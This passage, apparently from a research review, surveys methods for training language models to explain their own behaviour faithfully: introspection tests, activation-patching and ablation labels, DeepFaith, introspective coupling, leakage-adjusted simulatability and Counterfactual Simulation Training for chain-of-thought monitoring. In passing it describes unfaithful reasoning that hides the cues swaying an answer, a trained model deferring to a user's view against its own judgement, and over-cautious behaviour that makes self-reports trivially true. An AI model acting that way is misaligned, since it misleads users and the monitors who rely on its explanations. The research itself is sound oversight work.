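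Results from closely related models support the same interpretation. Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B explained the features as well as the target's own copy did. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and its own copy scored 43.5. These feature results do not demonstrate privileged access in the strict sense, because a different model did as well as the target's own copy or better.

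Li and colleagues describe the results as privileged access, but they also emphasise that explanations tend to be better when the explainer's activations are similar to the target's. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the pattern follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, while any other explainer has to learn how to align its space with the target's. This still gives developers a practical reason to start from a copy of the target, but it isn't evidence that the copy examines its own reasoning.

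Li and colleagues also report that self-explanation is about a hundred times as data-efficient as nearest neighbours. With 0.8% of the training features, which is still about 32,000 labelled features, the self-explainer had a judge score of about 54, or 71% of its final score. Nearest neighbours scored slightly higher with all the data, at 58.5, but the self-explainer was ahead on all three measures that used the simulator.

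The comparison with Qwen3-8B is more informative than the one with copying the nearest description, which is a weak baseline. With the same 0.8% of the data, Qwen reached a judge score of about 25, only 35% of its final score. However, Qwen started with a random projection, so it had to learn the translation from the same examples. The researchers fitted a projection in advance only for the 70B model, so it is unclear how much a better starting point would reduce Qwen's deficit.

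### Predicting what a patch will do

For the second kind of question, the researchers used activation patching on simple facts. Given "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers, the target model answers "France". The program then replaces the model's activation at "Paris" with the one from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes to "Italy", the explainer learns to write that the output would change to "Italy". The program patches a quarter of the layers at a time, using the average of the replacement activations across those layers.

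The target here was Qwen3-8B. An explanation counted as an exact match if it correctly predicted both whether the output changed and what it became. For Qwen's trained copy, 64.0% of explanations were exact matches, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. When Llama was the target, its own copy scored 48.6% and Qwen scored 41.7%.

The researchers then retrained the explainers with only the original text and the location of the patch, leaving out the replacement activation. Accuracy fell by just 4.1 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. The retrained Qwen explainer still scored 59.9%, more than the Llama explainer that did receive the activation. The explainers must therefore have made most of their correct predictions from the text and the location.

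The location of a patch helps predict its effect, because patches in some places nearly always change the answer and patches in others rarely do. In the training data for Llama, patching the last token of the subject, such as "Paris", in the first eight layers changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 cases. Patching a word such as "capital" in the last eight layers changed it in only 55 of 847. The researchers balanced the data to limit such patterns, but an explainer could still learn a lot from them without examining how the target model processed a particular sentence. Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in other tests, in which models had to predict labels computed from their own hidden layers. Simple classifiers given only the initial representations of the input words did as well as the models.

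A patching label shows whether one specific replacement changed the output, but it is less reliable as a general statement about what the activation does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the inserted activation may not fit the rest of the computation. A patch may also have no effect because another part of the network does the same job, or because the behaviour depends on a pattern spread across many activations.

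Patching one place at a time can also miss causes that work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compares patching single places with patching two at once in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of them, the interaction that the network's structure predicted was more than ten times as visible with the joint patch. Li and colleagues trained their explainer on patches at one token position, so it would not have learned to report such interactions.

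### Predicting the effect of removing a hint

The self-advantage was largest on the questions with hints. When Qwen was the target, its trained copy gave exactly the right explanation for 83.4% of the test questions, compared with 58.1% for the Llama explainer. When Llama was the target, the gap was smaller, at 63.8% to 56.7%. Both models needed the training. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer for only 8.6% of the questions, although the hint had changed its answer to 67% of them.

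A copy can win this comparison by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself to predict the answer without the hint. Qwen's copy would tend to give the same answer as Qwen, including the same mistakes, while Llama would tend to give its own. The copy could then compare this answer with the hinted one, without any access to how the hint affected the original computation. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation and suggest it may explain an earlier study's results. Self-simulation would still produce correct reports about the hint, which may be all a user needs.

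Other researchers disagree about how widely a self-advantage holds. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped simulators predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, including stronger ones. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no self-advantage for Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B after training them on the results of experiments an AI agent devised. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

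Ablation labels are the easiest of the three kinds to trust, because anyone can delete the hint and check whether the answer changes. But each label records only the effect of that deletion on that input. If a prompt contains two hints that both point to B, deleting either one alone may not change the answer. Both labels would then be "unchanged", even though the hints together caused the answer. A loan model that receives both a postcode and a district name could produce the same misleading result.

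The choice of what to delete matters too. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li notes that anyone can tell that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". An explainer trained on many such examples could score well by using common sense. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing hints that changed the target's answer in some cases but not in others.

### Labels from causes that researchers planted

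Researchers can also know a cause because they trained it into the model. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person's preferences were random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes. The models learned from examples of choices and never received the weights.

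Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how much each attribute mattered, and the models' reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that this second round of training had not covered. They also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models.

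A model cannot guess random weights from common sense, so this design removes a shortcut that affects many ablation labels. But the weights describe a stable preference across many choices, so a model could store a fact such as "this person dislikes high ceilings" and repeat it when asked, without monitoring how it made any particular decision.

### Labels from erasing one word at a time

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output, which makes them a cheap source of labels. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used one that erases a single word at a time:

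influence of word w = p(prediction | full text) − p(prediction | text without w)

Suppose a model gives "I hate waking up early" a 95% probability of being negative. If the probability is 40% without "hate" and 90% without "early", the words' influences are 0.55 and 0.05, so the label is "hate".

The researchers turned this word into explanations in three styles. The attribution style names the word, and the redaction style rewrites the sentence with the word blanked out. The counterfactual style replaces the word with one that should change the prediction, as in "I love waking up early". The researchers call these explanations pseudo-faithful because the explanations are more likely than the model's own to pass a faithfulness test but may still be untrue. The test edits the input as the explanation indicates and checks whether the prediction changes.

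Most of the labels also fail this test. On a set of tweets, erasing the word chosen as the label changed the prediction only 34.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of a model called Tulu-2 and 30.4% for the 13-billion version. Erasing the word each model originally gave as its answer changed the prediction 12.4% and 13.4% of the time. The labels' rates are about the highest that erasing one word could reach. With only two possible sentiments, if erasing the most influential word doesn't flip the prediction, erasing any other single word won't either. In the remaining cases, the prediction depended on several words or on none in particular, which a one-word explanation can't express.

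Doi and colleagues trained the models on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from their earlier training to limit forgetting. Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For attributions on tweets, the 7B model's score rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, close to the ceiling. The 13B model's score for counterfactual explanations rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Training on correct task answers without explanations produced no comparable gain.

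Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. The 13B model trained on attributions for tweets gained 7.2 points on SNLI, the sentence-pair task behind e-SNLI, and 4.4 points on classifying news. On tweets, it also improved at the redaction and counterfactual styles, which it had not been trained on. When the researchers allowed explanations of any length, its attribution score rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. Training in the redaction or counterfactual style did not transfer reliably to other tasks.

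The trained model output different words for different tasks, such as "hate" for sentiment and "Iraq" or "Google" for news, so it was not using a fixed list. But most people would also choose those words, so the model could have learned which words usually matter for a topic. Training a different model on the same labels would have helped to tell whether the explanations were specific to the target, but Doi and colleagues did not do this.

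The flip test also depends on how confident a model is in its predictions. Training on correct answers raised accuracy on the news task to about 90%, and the faithfulness score there fell for both models in all three styles. Attribution training instead lowered the 13B model's accuracy on news from 81.5% to 59.7%, although the researchers report no significant drop overall. A less certain classifier may change its answer more easily, so part of that model's gain on news, from 18.5% to 28.1%, could come from weaker predictions rather than better explanations. The counterfactual results are more convincing because the 13B model's score on the same task rose from 4.9% to 41.7% while its accuracy stayed at about 82%.

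### Filtering several methods and testing the explainer directly

Different attribution methods often disagree, so the choice of method affects what the explainer learns. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, collect explanations from up to 14 methods for each input. Each explanation gives a score to every word, image patch or table field. The program removes near-duplicates, then rates the rest on ten faithfulness measures and keeps only those that pass a threshold on all ten. A separate network, the explainer, learns from the survivors with the loss

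α × pattern loss + (1 − α) × correlation loss

The pattern loss penalises differences between the explainer's scores and the surviving explanations. For the correlation loss, the program removes sets of features, measures how much the target model's output changes, and correlates these changes with the total scores of the removed features. The loss is the negative of this correlation.

Suppose that removing the postcode changes a loan model's output by 0.6, while removing either income or debts changes it by 0.05. Scores of 0.8 for postcode and 0.1 for each of the others have a correlation of 1 with these changes, so the loss is −1. If the explainer gives the 0.8 to income instead, the correlation is −0.5 and the loss is 0.5. Unlike imitation, this term can correct an error that all the attribution methods share.

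Training starts with α near 1 and moves it towards 0, so the explainer first learns to imitate and then adjusts to the experiments. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* presents the same method and uses both terms because imitation alone cannot guarantee good labels, and training on only one term leads to poor convergence or limited quality. On a set of retinal scans, one faithfulness measure reached 0.475 with both terms, 0.231 with the pattern loss alone and 0.104 with the correlation loss alone.

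Guo and colleagues ranked DeepFaith against existing methods on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. It had the best average rank on 10 tasks and tied for the best on the other two. But they ranked the methods using the same 10 measures they had used to select the training explanations, so the ranking was not an independent test of faithfulness.

The researchers also prove that one set of scores can be optimal on all ten measures. The proof assumes that some set of scores exists whose sums best match the effects of removing any collection of feature sets, and this assumption can fail when features interact. In the earlier credit example, a short credit history and high card utilisation add 4 to the risk score, but only together, while a past delinquency adds 3. Removing either history or utilisation lowers the risk by 4, so each needs a higher score than delinquency. History and utilisation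 must then have a higher combined score than history and delinquency. But removing history and utilisation lowers the risk by only 4, while removing history and delinquency lowers it by 7, so no set of individual scores can put all these effects in the right order.

Once trained, DeepFaith explains an input without running the target model. For one image classifier, this took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 115 for a method that covers up parts of the image in turn. But DeepFaith doesn't check each new explanation against the target model. If a lender updated its loan model, the explanations would still be based on the old model until someone repeated the experiments and retrained the explainer.

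## Keeping explanations tied to changing behaviour

DeepFaith's explanations go out of date when a lender updates its loan model. A model that learns to explain itself has the same problem even if the lender changes nothing else, because training it on labels made from its own decisions adjusts the parameters that produce those decisions. Some decisions may change as a result, and a label such as "without the postcode, the decision would change to approve" may no longer be accurate, a problem called label drift.

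Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate copy. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the copy's own outputs change during training while its explanations still describe the original. In her essay, Li writes that a developer who wants a model to explain its current behaviour can make new labels continuously, make them at intervals, or keep the original labels and hope that the behaviour doesn't shift too much. Keeping the original labels takes the least compute, since every new label requires running the model again.

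An early experiment suggested that keeping the old labels might work. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply. They then changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without new examples of self-prediction. On held-out prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had partly followed the change in behaviour, although most were still wrong.

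### A penalty for changing behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when the labels stay fixed throughout explanation training. (This MIT team, which includes Li, is not the one behind DeepFaith.) Their loss is

average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) )

The first term is the explanation loss that Li and colleagues used. In it, q is a question about the model's behaviour, such as how its answer would change without a hint, and e is the correct reply, as determined by an experiment on the starting model.

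The second term is the behavioural regulariser. For an ordinary input x, it compares the probabilities that the starting model gave to each answer, p₀, with those the model gives now, p. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the starting model gave answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2. If training shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

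0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.09

If training reverses the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.83. In this loss, λ weights the behaviour term, not the explanation loss, so a larger λ more strongly discourages changes to the model's answers.

Without such a penalty, training could also make a report true by changing the behaviour it describes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, present this as a way to improve a model, such as one that claims to ignore users' suggested answers but is influenced by them. But they warn that a model can become consistent in useless ways, for example by behaving so cautiously that it never contradicts itself. A loan model that denied everyone could truthfully report that the postcode made no difference. The paper recommends combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness,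 or adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

### One question in four steps

To see how the test works, suppose the training data does not include the planet question from Li's hint experiment, which has a misleading hint that the answer is B.

1. The researchers run the starting model with and without the hint. It answers B with the hint and C without it, so the correct explanation of its behaviour is "The response would change to C."
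2. They make labels in the same way for thousands of other questions and train the model on them, while the regulariser penalises changes in its ordinary answers.
3. They run the trained model on both versions of the planet question. It now answers C both times, so the correct explanation has become "The response would not change from C."
4. They ask the trained model what would happen without the hint, and compare its reply with both explanations.

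If the model says its response would change to C, it correctly describes the starting model but not itself. Saying that its response would not change describes its current behaviour, even though no training label came from that behaviour. As in Li's experiments, an explanation counts as a match only if it is right about both whether the response changes and what the resulting answer is. Guo and colleagues call it "introspective coupling" when a model's explanations match its current behaviour more often than they match the starting model's behaviour.

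### Which behaviour the explanations matched

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, with a separate model for each of three tasks. The last column of the table covers only test cases where the old and current behaviour required different explanations.

| Task | Cue removed | Output | Resolved in favour of current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from MMLU | A hint such as "Hint: A" | A, B, C or D | 79% |
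| Personal disputes posted on Reddit | An instruction that frames the post as someone else's story | Whether the writer was in the wrong | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A description of the user's role | Refuse or comply | 63% |

Across all the exam questions, about 88% of explanations matched the model's current behaviour and 78.5% matched the starting model's. Before explanation training, Qwen gave correct explanations only 14% to 18% of the time across the three tasks, even with a few examples in the prompt.

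Without the regulariser, the effect reversed, and the explanations matched the starting model better than the current one. In the hint task, the unregularised model's behaviour changed sharply within the first 1,000 training steps, almost entirely in its answers to questions with hints. By the end of training, its answers with and without the hint both matched the starting model's on about 54% of questions, compared with about 86% for the regularised model.

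A model could pass this test trivially if its behaviour had become simpler. If it had learned to ignore every hint, it could always reply "would not change" and be right. But the trained model kept a similar mix of behaviours and was good at identifying both changed and unchanged answers. To check whether its new behaviour was easier to learn, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the first trained model's behaviour and explanations. The second model's explanations matched the first model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, the same rate at which the first model's explanations had matched the starting model's behaviour, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn from labels. Like the first model, the second explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had trained on.

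Guo and colleagues found the same pattern on the hint task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two other sizes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b. The result on refusals may be weaker because the task was harder. The model had to predict how a judge would classify a whole written response, rather than only which letter it would choose. The training data also contained very few cases in which removing the user's role led to a refusal, and the model never learned to predict these refusals.

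The regulariser limits changes in the model's behaviour but doesn't prevent them. For about a fifth of held-out exam questions, at least one of the model's two answers changed after training. A lender therefore could not use this method to explain its existing loan model. It would have to deploy the retrained model, whose decisions would sometimes differ, because the explanations would apply only to that model.

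### Whether answers and explanations share a computation

Guo and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to produce explanations with some of the same computation that produces its answers. To test this, they used activation patching on pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question into the other at different layers and words. Each time, they measured the effect on the model's answer and, separately, on its prediction of whether the answer would change:

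effect = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

The scores come from logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. If the original question scores −2, the source question scores 3, and the patch raises the original's score to 0, the effect is 2/5, or 0.4. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully reproduced the source's output.

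Across patching positions, the correlation between effects on answers and effects on explanations was 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser, and 0.20 in the starting model. These comparisons matter because both prompts contain the same question, so a patch that changed how the model read the question could affect both outputs. The unregularised model is the better comparison because the starting model could barely produce explanations.

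The high correlation is for the answer the model gives with the hint. A correct explanation must also state the answer the model would give without the hint, and the evidence for a shared computation is weaker for that answer. When the researchers repeated the test with it, the effects were correlated only when they copied activations from a "would change" question into a "would not change" question. In the other direction, patches that shifted the answer did not shift the explanation. The largest effects were also about half the size. This version of the test is noisier because the patched words differ between the two prompts, but the researchers have no explanation for the difference between the two directions.

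A model can use the same computation to produce its behaviour and to explain it without monitoring that computation. Singh and colleagues point out that language models use their activations for every task, including judging the sentiment of a text, and nobody takes that as evidence of introspection. The model might be using self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues propose as the mechanism behind their own results. Self-simulation would also explain why the explanations change along with the behaviour, because a model that answers the question afresh has to use its current parameters. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness.

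### How far labels can differ from behaviour

The failure without the regulariser led Guo and colleagues to propose that coupling depends on how well the labels agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. They tested this on the hint task, first by varying λ across five orders of magnitude. At a λ of about 0.005 and above, explanations matched current behaviour better than old behaviour. The model's answers also became much closer to the starting model's at about 0.005. But the labels came from the starting model too, so this experiment could not show whether the trained model had to stay close to its old behaviour or to the labels.

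To separate the two, the researchers made new labels at every training step. A chosen share correctly described the model's behaviour at that step, and the rest were randomly wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither the current nor the old behaviour well. The model's similarity to its starting version stayed at about 50%, so the share of correct labels seemed to matter more than similarity to the starting version.

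The 70% threshold probably does not apply more widely. The researchers used five times their usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because at the usual rate even a large share of wrong labels did little damage. The errors they tested were also random, whereas label drift causes systematic errors, since an outdated label correctly describes an earlier model.

Labels from another model have systematic errors too. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the regulariser kept Qwen's behaviour close to its starting point. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's. But the share matching its current behaviour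 fell from 88% with only Qwen labels to 69% with only Llama labels.

This suggests that developers could reuse one set of labels for several similar models, with some loss of accuracy. The result is also hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold of 70%, since Llama's labels agreed with Qwen's behaviour much less often than that. The lower learning rate in this experiment may account for the difference. It may also have been easier for Qwen to work out its own answers than to imitate Llama's, in which case it learned the form of the task from the labels and supplied the content itself.

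Two further experiments fit the hypothesis poorly. In one, the researchers tried six learning rates. Coupling was absent at the lowest, and the gap between the two match rates widened as the learning rate rose, even though the model's behaviour moved further from the labels. If agreement with the labels were the main condition, the gap should have shrunk. The researchers count this as evidence against their hypothesis and suggest that large training steps might lead the model to produce explanations with the same computation it uses to answer.

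The gap may have widened partly because the old and current behaviour came to require different explanations on more of the test questions. Only those questions contribute to the gap. Suppose that 79% of explanations on them match the current behaviour and 11% match the old. The gap is then 6.8 percentage points if those questions make up 10% of the test and 27.2 points if they make up 40%, although the model is no better at explaining itself. This effect cannot fully explain the widening, because the unregularised model also drifted a long way and its gap went in the opposite direction.

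The other experiment used LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute. It keeps the original parameters fixed and learns an adjustment to them. The adjustment's rank limits how complex it can be. Behaviour drifted at every rank tested, but coupling appeared only at ranks of 96 and above. Low-rank adjustments may teach a model the labels without connecting its explanations to its answers.

### Behaviour learned alongside explanations

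Developers usually train a model for several purposes at once, and training for any of them can change its behaviour. To test whether explanations would still match a model's behaviour as it changed, Guo and colleagues taught Qwen to answer nonsense science questions, such as which "microphase label" a "sorvian crystal specimen" receives, while it learned to explain its use of hints on real exam questions. The model learned answers to the nonsense questions but received no explanations.

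The model still gave the right explanation for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions could predict its behaviour only at chance. The result on new questions is more convincing. These questions have no correct answers, and without a hint the model spread its choices almost evenly across the four options. It nearly always followed a hint, so it could have guessed that removing one would usually change its answer, but to give a full explanation it also had to name the arbitrary option it would have chosen instead.

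The researchers also mixed explanation training with more realistic data, including user conversations, web text and direct refusals of harmful requests. One dataset contained warm, empathetic replies, which tend to make a model more likely to agree with users. In all four combinations they tried, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour better than they matched the starting model's behaviour. They also matched the new behaviour better than explanations from a model given only explanation training. A developer could therefore ask a model about side effects of its other training without making new labels, at least for the kinds of cue the model had learned to explain.

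The extra training had little effect on most general benchmarks, except in the model trained on refusal explanations and web text. That model's score fell by 6.7 points on a test of truthfulness and by about 5 points on grade-school mathematics. The researchers did not report scores for a model trained on the web text alone, so it is unclear whether the explanation training caused the drops.

### What the explanations cover

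Each model learned to explain one kind of cue and answered questions in a fixed format, which was the same for exam questions and nonsense questions. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to explain the effect of hints could explain its refusals, and they leave open whether broader training would give similar results.

The method also needs cues that change the model's behaviour only some of the time. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, nearly every label will be "would not change". The model can then learn to repeat that reply without using any information about its own behaviour. This is a practical obstacle for safety training, which is meant to make refusals consistent.

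A developer must also know which cue to ask about, because the question "How would your answer change without this hint?" already specifies the possible cause. A rejected loan applicant would ask why the model denied the loan, and might not think to ask whether their postcode affected the decision.

Finally, these explanations describe what the model would do under a particular change, not how it reaches its decision. One model might follow a hint because it treats the user as an authority, and another because it copies the last letter in the prompt. Both could correctly report that their answer would change to C without the hint. Similarly, a loan model could correctly report that a different postcode would reverse its decision, whether it used the postcode as a sign of house prices, past repayments or the applicant's race.

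## Rewarding explanations that let others predict the model

A rejected loan applicant wants to know in plain words why the model denied the loan, but experiments can't determine the ideal wording. A developer can still reward explanations that help a simulator predict the target model's output. Researchers call this property simulatability. Training this way requires the target model's outputs but no reference explanation.

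An explanation can earn a perfect score without being faithful if the simulator only has to predict the output being explained. Suppose the loan classifier denies an application because of the postcode, and the simulator must predict that decision. The explanation "this application does not qualify" reveals the decision, so it earns a perfect score without giving a reason. The false explanation "income too low" also earns a perfect score, because it implies a denial.

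Now suppose the simulator must predict the decision on a copy of the application with a different postcode. "This application does not qualify" no longer helps. "Income too low" leads the simulator to predict another denial, but the classifier approves the copy. An explanation that mentions the postcode would help the simulator predict the approval.

### Adjusting for explanations that give away the answer

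An early attempt at this kind of reward kept the original input and corrected for leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a T5 model as the simulator to predict the target model's answer from the input alone, the explanation alone, and both together. An explanation counted as leaking if the simulator could get the answer from it alone. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leaked.

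The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) handles the two groups separately and gives them equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from non-leaking explanations)

The gain is the simulator's accuracy with the input and explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, meaning they give away the answer, and they raise accuracy from 70% to 95%. The other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The gains for the two groups are 25 and −10 points, and the LAS is their average, 7.5. A plain average over all 100 explanations would be 21.5 points, because 90 of them leak.

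Adjusting for leakage changed the results a great deal. On e-SNLI, the simulator's accuracy was above 93% with every set of explanations, but LAS ranged from −15.8 to 6.7, with human explanations at 4.3. The lowest score came from a T5 model that wrote its explanations without access to its own answers. Its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. When nearly all explanations leak, the scores are imprecise because half of each score depends on the few that don't.

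Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The ratings did not correlate with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Training on such ratings would therefore reward leakage.

### Training on the adjusted score

LAS counts right and wrong predictions, so it provides no gradient. The researchers trained on a related reward that uses the simulator's probabilities:

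reward = α × p(answer | input, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation)

The second term penalises leakage. Suppose one explanation restates the decision, so the simulator predicts it with a probability of 1 whether or not it sees the application. Another explanation gives the postcode as the reason, and the simulator gives the decision a probability of 0.9 with the application and 0.6 without it. At α = 0.5, the reward is 0 for the restatement and 0.15 for the postcode explanation. At α = 0.9, the rewards are 0.80 and 0.75, so the restatement gets the higher reward.

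The target model trained on this reward together with a prediction loss and a loss for imitating human explanations, while the simulator trained alongside it. The researchers tried two model designs on two datasets. One training method, based on reinforcement learning, was unstable. With the other, only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1, so by this measure the explanations still hurt more than they helped. In one of the CoS-E models, the share of explanations that leaked fell from 85.6% to 75.2%.

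The leakage penalty conflicts with giving good reasons. A clear reason for denying a request usually reveals that it was denied, and the researchers say that leakage does not make an explanation bad. Asking the simulator about a changed input avoids the conflict, because an explanation can reveal the original answer without determining the new one.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) presents a five-step training method based on changed inputs. The method, abbreviated CST, treats the reasoning that a model writes before its answer as the explanation.

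1. **Make pairs of inputs.** In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the counterfactual question leaves it out. In a more general version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking which item is least likely instead of most likely. The program keeps a related question only if the target model and the simulator answer it differently, so the simulator can't succeed by answering it for itself.
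2. **Run the target model on both questions.** The program samples one chain of reasoning for each question with a cue and 16 for each question in the general version.
3. **Score the reasoning.** The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the target model's answer to the counterfactual question. It also makes the prediction without the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
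4. **Rewrite the failures.** If none of the reasoning led to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites it, for example to state that the cue changed the answer. The program allows ten attempts and keeps a version that makes the simulator's prediction correct. The failed original becomes a bad example.
5. **Train on the good and bad examples.** The program then repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds.

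If 80% of the original reasoning passes and rewriting repairs 90% of the rest, 98% of the questions have a good example. The training data also includes many of the target model's ordinary answers to the counterfactual questions, which helps keep the model's behaviour stable.

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, the loss is

−R × log p(good text) − λ × R × log(1 − p(bad text))

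Each text consists of the reasoning and the answer. λ weights the penalty on bad examples, and R is the importance of the example. The researchers set λ to 0.4. Real texts have tiny probabilities, but suppose that R is 1 and the model gives the good text a probability of 0.2 and the bad one 0.5. The loss is 1.61 + 0.28 = 1.89. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.69 + 0.09 = 0.78.

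The researchers set R to 5 when the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right. Reasoning can help only when the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which usually happens when a cue has swayed the model. The good text then includes the swayed answer, so a large R trains the model to follow cues as well as to report them. With R set to 5, the rate at which cues changed answers stayed roughly constant in the larger models.

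### Scoring the detection of cues

When the counterfactual question only removes a cue, the simulator has to detect whether the cue changed the answer. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because cues usually have no effect. The six cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about 16% of the time. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would be about 84% accurate but would miss every case in which the cue changed the answer.

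They therefore used the G-mean, which combines recall and the false alarm rate. Recall is the share of swayed answers that the simulator detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of unswayed answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue.

G-mean = √( recall × (1 − false alarm rate) )

With a recall of 0.40 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, the G-mean is √(0.40 × 0.95), or about 0.62. With a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, it is √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.90. A simulator that always predicts "no change" scores 0, as does one that always predicts that the cue changes the answer.

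### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean on MMLU questions with cues by 35 points, which the paper's summary describes as a gain in monitor accuracy. On four other datasets, covering sentence pairs, ethics and law, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. For the sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The simulator's predictions barely improved when it was not shown the reasoning, so the gains came from the reasoning rather than from changes in the answers.

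One question in the ethics data came from someone who had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving for breakfast. The prompt ended with a user's opinion that this was morally acceptable. Before training, the model noted the opinion in its reasoning and gave the same answer, but justified it on other grounds. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's answer. A simulator could now predict that the model would answer differently without the opinion.

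The new reasoning may also have changed how the model reaches its answer. The model writes the reasoning first, so a sentence about deferring to the user can itself cause the model to give the user's answer. The sentence is then true of the trained model, but it does not show that the original model also weighed the question and then deferred.

Describing the simulator test in Qwen3-235B's prompt, without training, raised its G-mean by about 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. Larger models gained more from training. On unfamiliar cues, CST raised Qwen3-4B from 35% to 61% and Qwen3-235B from 35% to 70%. The skill also carried over to new subjects. After training on MMLU, gpt-oss-20b improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions.

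On the general counterfactual questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that came from better explanations. The advantage of having the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points for sentence pairs and from 1.5 to 3 points for questions about justice. In the other two datasets, the simulator improved even without the reasoning, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. There was no gain on MMLU.

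Another experiment, which put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original, suggests why. The model learned to describe how it would respond to a cue, but it had to guess which cue would appear. It might discuss a comment that marked an answer as correct when the counterfactual question instead quoted a professor. A model explaining a loan decision has the same problem, because it can't know which of many possible changes the applicant will ask about. Training on cues also did not improve results on the general questions, or vice versa.

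### Rewriting failed explanations

CST can also run as ordinary reinforcement learning, without rewriting, but the model must then produce a good explanation by chance before training can reinforce it. On MMLU with cues, CST with rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. The paper therefore describes rewriting as five times as efficient. Rewriting also did better on unfamiliar cues, scoring 81% against about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it nearly unchanged at 133.

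Hase and Potts chose a simulator that favoured reinforcement learning for this comparison, which makes the advantage of rewriting more convincing. But that advantage depends on how easily the rewriter can fix a failed explanation. With cues, nearly every rewrite succeeded, because the rewriter only had to state the cue's effect. On the general questions, success levelled off at 70% to 80%, so they combined rewriting with extra samples.

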